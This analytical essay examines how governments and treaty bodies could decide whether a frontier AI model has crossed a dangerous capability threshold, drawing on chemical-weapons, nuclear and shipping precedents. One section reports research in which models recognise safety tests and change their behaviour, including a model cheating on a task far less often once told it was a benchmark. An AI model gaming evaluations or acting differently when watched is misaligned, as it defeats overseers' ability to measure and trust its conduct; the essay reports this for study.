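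Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a voluntary version in November. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss figures. He is keen to collaborate on shared measures but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

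Loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much better at hacking while its loss stayed the same. Even with a common measure, each company would still apply the limit to itself.

### Outside tests and export controls

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on OpenAI's models. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In the institute's view, the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

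The tests are good evidence of what the models can do, but they do not match OpenAI's definition exactly. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The tests also used only one simulated network, while the definition refers to "many well-defended systems".

The models also ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. Negotiators would have to settle in advance whether a threshold applies to a model with or without its safeguards, because the same model could cross it without them but not with them. Testing without safeguards makes more sense if the worry is that someone will steal the model or get around its restrictions.

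The institute's opinion makes OpenAI's finding more credible because the institute did not build the models. But the "Critical" level is part of OpenAI's own policy, and OpenAI decides what happens if a model reaches it.

A government can impose consequences without publishing a finding. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls at the end of the month after reviewing national security concerns. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the department never explained the controls.

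Without stated criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the department thought the models had crossed a threshold, or what had changed by the time it relented. The order took the models out of use, which neither Anthropic's declaration nor the British tests did. But other governments had no part in the decision and no published reasoning to check, so they could hardly treat the order as evidence that a model was dangerous.

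### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could in principle give all governments a shared account of the evidence. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a global dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Minkara writes in an article for the UN's information centre in Washington that the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

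The Assembly took a recorded vote on the appointments at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour.

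The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the panel as constituted, and called both the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, whom it linked to a leading state-owned bank.

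The panel's mandate gives little reason for the American fear of regulation. The panel is to issue an annual report of scientific assessments that "synthesize and analyse existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It has no power to make binding findings. The United States lost the vote, but the decision required nothing of American companies.

The panel is also poorly suited to making threshold findings. If it relies on existing research, it will miss evidence that companies keep to themselves, such as the forecasts behind Anthropic's declaration. An annual report is also slow relative to AI progress. In April 2026 the British institute reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December two models had solved the hardest network the institute had built.

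The panel might still help governments agree on what a threshold means and what counts as evidence for it. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they will write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. If the panel did this well, a later treaty body could adopt its methods.

### A draft treaty in which two governments decide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft AI treaty with commentary. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction.

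The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability. The researchers would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations, that developers may use in training.

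Under Article IV, each member bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and may use only listed techniques, while smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. The main limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about three times as many operations to train.

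The draft's limits on computation avoid most arguments about whether a model is dangerous, on which two governments may never agree. Inspectors with access to the code, data and chips can estimate how much computation a model used. The commentary compares the limits to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Article II of the draft presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

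However, a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. The researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then go unmonitored. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and allows the limits to be changed. It gives a technical body controlled by the United States and China the task of judging which capabilities have become dangerous at lower levels of computation.

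These two countries are the only initial members of the draft's Executive Council. The Council appoints the head of the technical body, called the Director-General, as at the OPCW. All of the Council's "proactive" decisions require consensus, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can block it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either country's inspectors | The run may not start without both |
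| Pausing a run that shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour | Technical body | The United States or China | The run stops until the technical body considers it safe |
| Changing a limit in an emergency | Director-General | The United States or China, at the latest after 30 days | The new limit applies at once |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Executive Council | The United States or China | The host must grant access within 24 hours |
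| Finding that a member has broken the agreement | Executive Council | The United States or China | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, or a call for sanctions or force |

The pause order comes closest to a threshold finding, because the technical body would issue it after seeing what a model can do. But the draft does not define "worrisome", so the officials would have wide discretion. Either power could also veto an order, even one about its own model. Neither Article III, on voting, nor Article XI, on disputes, excludes an accused member from the decision.

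The main exception to joint control is the Director-General's emergency power to lower a limit before the two governments have agreed, if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The text is less clear about whether a member could cancel it sooner, because Article III lets each member veto the technical body's decisions, but the emergency clause provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days".

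Other countries could raise concerns and request inspections, but they would have no vote. The Council could invite them to its discussions and add other powerful states, each of which would also gain a veto. A French company planning a medium-sized training run would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, while France would have no similar right over runs in those countries.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic. They argue that no AI agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that a small Council can change the rules faster than a large one. Speed matters, and two governments can agree more quickly than 193. But they can also deadlock more easily, because there is no third member to pressure the one that refuses.

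The draft's alarming answer to deadlock is to let individual members act on their own. Under Article XII, any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, with force as a last resort, and the member must publicly explain its aims and the conditions for stopping. The other members agree not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding that its own action was unjustified.

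In effect, each member could decide for itself whether a threshold had been crossed and act on that finding. The United States, Britain and France did much the same in April 2018, when they bombed Syrian sites based on their own assessments of Douma. Under the draft, a government confident in its own intelligence could act even if a veto stopped the Council from reaching a conclusion. That may deter cheating, but it also means that a mistaken government could start a war between nuclear powers over a data centre.

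### Borrowing from the nuclear and chemical treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is an earlier draft, from 2023, for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It takes principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another proposed AI treaty. It also mentions that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had supported an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

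A treaty can borrow from these models without adopting their voting rules. Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, presumably meaning the IAEA's board. But that board has 35 members and decides most questions by a simple majority, with no veto. It can find a state in breach of its inspection agreement even if that state objects, and report the case to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members do have a veto.

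The researchers also modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed how they are authorised. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An inspection under the draft AI agreement needs approval from both the United States and China, and the inspected country must also accept the inspectors.

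An AI treaty closer to the OPCW's practice since 2018 would let its staff determine whether a threshold had been crossed and leave governments to vote only on the response. No state could then veto the finding, but the staff would still need access to the model.

The nuclear comparison fits a computing limit better than a capability threshold. IAEA inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which they can weigh, and AI inspectors could similarly count chips and estimate how long they had run. Whether inspectors find a capability such as autonomous hacking depends on which tests they choose and how skilfully they use the model. A model that passes a sound test has the ability, but a capable model can still fail if the inspectors use it badly, so a government that wanted to avoid a finding could always point to the failed tests.

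## Whether a majority could overrule a great power on AI

In June 2018, governments voted to give the OPCW's staff the job of identifying attackers in Syria. They endorsed the Joint Investigative Mechanism's earlier findings but made no new finding and imposed no penalty. Saying that they "bypassed" Russia's veto conflates three acts: creating a body that can make findings, making a finding, and imposing consequences. A majority might manage the first against a great power's wishes and still fail at the other two.

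### Three acts and what each would need

On 29 May 2018, Britain and its partners asked for a session, and 29 days later they won the vote to create the investigative body, although its investigators did not start work for another year. Britain and its partners needed a treaty that Russia had already joined, a plenary that could delegate work to its staff, and two-thirds of the votes cast. An AI agreement would need the same conditions, along with a budget that a majority could pass. Without such an agreement, the UN General Assembly can still create a body by vote, as it did in 2016 to collect evidence on Syria, but it cannot order a government or company to let that body in.

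The investigators then reached their findings without a vote. In its fifth report, the OPCW leaves legal judgements to others, and an AI agreement could divide the work the same way. The agreement's staff might report that a model broke into a certain kind of network in nine out of ten test runs, and governments would decide what to do about it.

That division would be harder to maintain for AI. Whether a helicopter dropped a cylinder is a question of fact, but whether a capability is dangerous depends partly on how much risk people will accept. Negotiators would have to agree on that level of risk beforehand and define the threshold as a specific test result. Otherwise the staff would be making policy, and governments could fairly object.

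The consequences for Syria came last and were weak. It lost its OPCW vote in 2021, and in 2023 the Conference recommended export restrictions. According to the Clingendael Spectator, some opponents had predicted in 2018 that the decision would be a "pyrrhic victory", because the Convention sends the gravest cases back to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The special session had been called because the Security Council was paralysed, so these opponents saw the process as circular, and they were right that it would not lead to binding sanctions.

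An AI agreement could avoid the circle by setting the consequence of a finding in advance. A company might have to withhold a model as soon as the staff declared that the model had crossed the threshold, with no further vote. But a government that knows a finding will automatically block a release by its leading company will fight much harder, before signing, over who may make findings.

Governments in the majority could also ban a model from their own markets or refuse to host the data centres that run it, without anyone's permission. A few of them control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, although the machines contain American parts, which gives the United States some control over them too. Market bans would hurt a company that wanted to sell its model but would do less to restrain one that used its model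 only for internal research, and some of the most worrying thresholds concern that use.

### An invented vote

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 120 states have joined an AI agreement with the OPCW's voting rule. Some propose that the agreement's staff test advanced models and declare whether any has crossed a threshold. 54 states vote in favour, 20 vote against, 26 abstain and 20 are absent.

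The motion passes with 73% of the votes cast (54 of 74), although only 45% of the parties support it. It would still pass with 27 votes against, so the opponents need eight more votes to block it, which could come from the 46 parties that took neither side. They could also block it by persuading five supporters to vote against it. A walkout would be harder to organise because the quorum is 61, so all 20 opponents and 20 of the abstainers would have to leave.

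Suppose that the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading AI companies, are both among the 20 that voted no. The staff have a valid mandate and possibly a budget, but the models they most need to test belong to companies in those two countries. They can study whatever those companies sell or publish, but they need someone to give them access to an unreleased model. In 2018, by contrast, Russia opposed the investigation, but most of the evidence, including the gas cylinders, soil samples and witnesses, was outside Russia.

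The majority would have a much better prospect if only one of the United States and China voted no, which is also the closest parallel to the Syrian case. In 2018 the majority included three of the five permanent members of the Security Council, with their intelligence, money and diplomatic reach. An AI majority that included the United States could expect help in tracing chips that had gone to China, and one that included China might get similar help against American companies.

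Negotiators could require a second majority, for instance of parties that together host half the world's AI computing power, so that every decision has the support of states able to carry it out. But if the United States and China together hosted more than half, they could jointly block any decision, and one of them might be able to do so alone.

### Joining a treaty that can outvote its members

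When Russia ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it had little reason to expect that the other members would one day outvote it over an ally's war. Any government negotiating an AI treaty today can see that this happened in 2018. China was also on the losing side of that vote, and the United States lost the General Assembly's vote on appointing the AI panel's members by 117 to 2. Both countries have good reason to refuse a rule that would let a majority outvote them on their most valuable technology. Scher and colleagues accepted this when they gave both countries a veto in their draft treaty.

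Yet great powers accept majority voting when they expect to win. In April 2002, a special session of the OPCW that the United States had sought voted to remove the organisation's first Director-General, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. It helped the United States that abstentions did not count. A government that believes it has more supporters than its rival might prefer majority voting to a system in which the rival can block every inspection. The rival would presumably also expect to be outvoted and insist on consensus.

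The two countries might also let the staff make findings without a vote, since a finding alone imposes little on them, but keep a veto over the response. The Syrian experience suggests that this arrangement would be useful, because the findings gave other governments grounds to act on their own, but also that the veto would be used.

### A ban to enforce

By 2018 the Convention had banned chemical weapons for 21 years, and the Fact-Finding Mission had been confirming attacks in Syria for four. The majority only had to add the task of identifying who was responsible. No government at the session defended the use of sarin.

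AI has no equivalent of the treaty ban on chemical weapons. A company that builds a model with a dangerous capability usually breaks no international rule, and OpenAI itself announced its model's "Critical" rating. A finding would have no legal meaning until governments agreed on what should follow, and a majority that tried to create the rule and the investigators together would be asking for much more than Britain did. Opponents would also have a stronger legal case than Russia had for calling the change an amendment.

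A finding that a model has crossed a threshold, however, need not accuse anyone. It resembles the work of the Fact-Finding Mission, which Russia accepted for years before turning against it. Governments might tolerate a body that describes capabilities more readily than one that assigns guilt. But they would probably become less tolerant once its descriptions could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market.

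Britain, which led the campaign in 2018, is now working on the missing groundwork. In an answer of 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said the prime minister had called for international agreement on "four key guardrails" for AI and would put safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20. The AI Security Institute is also due to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Common standards could give future investigators a definition to apply, but the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia.

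### Testing a model instead of examining a crater

The investigators in Syria were reconstructing events that could not be repeated. Their evidence decayed, passed through unknown hands, or lay in places they could not reach. An AI evaluator is in some respects much better off. If the developer keeps a copy of the model, rival laboratories can run the same test on it repeatedly, even years later. Disputes about a broken chain of custody need not last long, because anyone with access can repeat the test.

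Unlike a rusty cylinder, a model may react to being examined. During safety tests, models often remark that they are probably being tested, and sometimes they act differently as a result. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six of the OpenAI models they measured did worse in the tests than in comparable real use.

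That is the opposite of what one would fear from a model that behaves better when it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, with a correct purpose and an incorrect one moving them in opposite directions. They suspect that models often guess wrongly what an evaluator is looking for and act on the guess.

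At least one newer model seems to behave differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum writer peralice, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when peralice added one line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work, used a single task, and calls it very tentative.

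Chinese models have the same problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that they went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted that a scenario it was working through was probably fictional.

These studies concern models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. A model that breaks into a hardened network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test. Detection matters most for a negative result, because the model might have held back, and for any threshold defined by conduct, such as whether a system obeys instructions to stop. A hostile government would find it hard to dispute a positive finding of capability. It could much more easily dispute a declaration that a model was safe, and because the errors can run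 in either direction, each side could claim that the test had misled the inspectors in the other's favour.

### Evidence that the developer controls

Assad's government kept the attribution team out of Syria for five years, but the team still attributed chemical attacks to it, using witnesses, photographs and fragments that had left the country. Some evidence about AI is just as accessible. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published it, and outsiders can test a commercial one through its ordinary interface. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so satellites can find them. Employees can talk to investigators, as defectors do.

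But much of what matters about a company's most advanced work stays inside the company. The fullest outside look at such work so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free.

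METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own threshold is broadly a doubling of progress, so that range runs from well below the threshold to far above it. A government that disliked the central figure could reject it without accusing METR of dishonesty.

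Access to company data changed the result. Using Anthropic's own benchmark index, METR estimated that scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump in the spring. He thinks the internal models rule that out. An investigator without access to the company might have reported in good faith that nothing unusual was happening.

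Anthropic also decided what METR could publish. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, the details it could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

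A British parliamentary committee then tried to see the rest, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to hand over the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from showing it to a committee privately.

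Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because if the redacted pages explain how to do AI research twice as fast, publishing them would spread the acceleration that worries METR. Byrne's answer is the usual one in arms control, where inspectors see confidential material and report only their conclusions to members. This depends on members trusting the inspectors, and the quarrel over Douma shows how quickly that trust can fail, even when the confidential material concerns only chlorine. With AI, either the Chinese government would have to accept a finding based on evidence that only inspectors had seen, or the American government would have to let Chinese nationals see that evidence.

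All of this happened at a company that had invited its examiners and broadly agreed with their conclusions. If an AI treaty body sought the same material against the US government's wishes, the company might not be free to cooperate. The government has already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it could try to use such controls to keep technical data from foreign inspectors.

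Even people who accept the same evidence can disagree about whether it meets a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) left that question open for the models of 15 July, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who thought after reading her colleagues' November assessment that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. The later date explains some of the difference, but a good deal also depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy.

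### When the great power is the one accused

Russia was protecting an ally in 2018. When suspicion fell on Russia itself, over Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine, the OPCW identified chemicals and helped other governments investigate but never named a Russian perpetrator on its own authority. This bodes poorly for an AI body that would mainly oversee American and Chinese companies.

International bodies have occasionally ruled against a great power on a question it cared about. In 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, a tribunal formed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China had accepted compulsory dispute settlement when it joined the convention, but it refused to take part in the case and declared the ruling void. Other governments still cite the ruling, but China kept its artificial islands.

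AI differs from both cases because a finding would usually concern a company, and a government may have its own dispute with that company, as Washington had with Anthropic in June 2026. Washington might accept, or even welcome, an international finding that supported a restriction it already wanted. That seems less likely once officials regard a model as a military asset, or when the finding would stop an American company but not its Chinese competitor.

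A smaller country might also be the one that has to admit inspectors. Treaties usually give inspectors access through the state that controls the territory, and companies train and run models in data centres abroad. If an American company built a model in a third country that had joined the agreement, that country could admit inspectors over American objections. It would then risk losing its supply of chips, so the rest of the majority would need to give it a good deal of protection.

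### The time available

The attribution team named those responsible between three and nine years after the attacks. That was slow for the victims, but the findings kept their value because a government that used sarin in 2017 is just as responsible for it in 2026. A finding about an AI model loses its value faster. At the pace METR estimates, Anthropic would make as much progress in the two years the team spent on Kafr Zeita as it previously made in four, and the model under investigation would have been replaced long before the team finished.

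An AI investigation need not take so long. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published a week later, and the British institute tests models before their release. Much of the delay in Syria came from missing access and a backlog of old cases, and an AI body with a standing mandate would face neither if developers cooperated. Speed therefore also depends on developers' consent. The British institute can test early because, as the minister told the UK Parliament, it "maintains strong relationships with frontier AI developers". A body imposed by a hostile majority would start without such relationships.

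An agreement could save time by creating the body and approving its tests years in advance. Even a perfectly organised campaign like the one in 2018 would take a month to reach a vote and perhaps a year for the investigators to begin.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The best example of a majority making a finding over great-power opposition comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 12 June 2025 its board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against the country in almost twenty years. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted no. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran had failed for years to explain them credibly.

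Iran replied the same day that it would open a new enrichment site and install more advanced centrifuges at another. Israel attacked the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country in early July. The bombing probably had more to do with this than the board's vote, but Iranian officials blamed the agency for helping to bring about the attacks. The agency had its finding but could no longer see what Iran was doing with its enriched uranium. An AI body would be in the same position if a great power expelled it after an unwelcome report.

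The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 is a more encouraging precedent for anyone designing an AI agreement. When the Security Council lifted the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, it arranged for them to return automatically 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could not stop their return, because it would only defeat the resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won four votes, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China denied that the procedure was valid.

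Russia and China had agreed to that arrangement ten years earlier, as part of a bargain they wanted. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement, so that restrictions on a model took effect after a finding and stayed in force until governments agreed to lift them. This would solve the veto problem formally, but Russia and China later refused to recognise the sanctions, which shows that a great power can still decline to apply the result.

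### Shipping and American pressure

In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization approved a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions by 63 votes to 16, or 80% of the votes for and against. They met again in October to consider adopting it. Adoption required a two-thirds majority. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus abstained, while the rest of the European Union opposed the delay.

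The United States only needed to delay the plan. An adjournment takes a simple majority, so opponents could win one without testing whether the plan had two-thirds in favour. The delay mattered because new rules normally take 16 months to come into force, which would have meant a start in 2027. Even if members adopted the plan as soon as the session resumed, ships would not face the charge before 2028. The same manoeuvre might work in the invented vote on AI. If all 54 supporters voted against an adjournment, the opponents would need 55 votes from the other 66 parties.

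This is the strongest recent evidence against expecting a repeat of 2018. Russia lobbied hard over Syria but had little to offer most members or withhold from them. The United States could threaten nearly every trading nation, and did so over a charge on shipping fuel. It would have more reason to do so over AI, and it would also have more leverage because many of those countries rely on American models and chips. China has comparable leverage over its own trading partners.

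The shipping treaty also has a rule much like the second majority suggested for the hypothetical vote. Once members adopt a change of this kind, it takes effect unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. The United States has a small merchant fleet, so the rule gave it no veto, and it found other means of blocking a change.

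### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under a treaty on inhumane weapons, which requires its members to decide by consensus. They agreed on a mandate for the talks in 2013, but by late 2026 they had still not agreed to make any rules legally binding. In March 2022 Russia objected to the agenda of one meeting, so the delegates could at first talk only informally.

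In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A majority that large would have passed almost any decision at the OPCW. It made no difference to the talks in Geneva, because one government can block consensus there and several of the countries most interested in these weapons were content to let the talks continue.

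A serious argument for consensus is that the countries that build the weapons take part in the talks. Frustrated governments have twice left the same forum and written a treaty elsewhere, banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Both bans have still saved many lives, because dozens of other countries used to make or lay these weapons. But advanced AI comes from so few countries that a ban without the United States and China would leave out most of what it was meant to control.

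### Whether great powers would insist on consensus or leave

The United States and China would probably demand consensus, or an equivalent of a veto, before joining an AI agreement with real consequences. The American reaction to a scientific panel that can only write reports suggests this, as does the pressure Washington applied over shipping. Even if a majority rule survived the negotiations, a great power that lost an important vote could withdraw. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice.

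Russia's conduct since 2018 is the main evidence on the other side. It lost the vote, then the budget vote, then its seat on the Executive Council, but it has not left the OPCW. Leaving would have restricted its trade in chemicals and looked like an admission of guilt. An AI agreement could discourage countries from leaving in the same way, by limiting non-members' trade in chips or access to markets. That would put more pressure on China, which still wants foreign chips, than on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

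The better reason for a great power to stay would be its bargain with the other great power. If an agreement gave Washington its only reliable information about Chinese AI projects, and Beijing its only reliable information about American ones, either government would lose that information by leaving and would free its rival from the same limits. It might therefore accept losing a vote on a particular model, but the remaining members could outvote it only while it valued that bargain more than the model.
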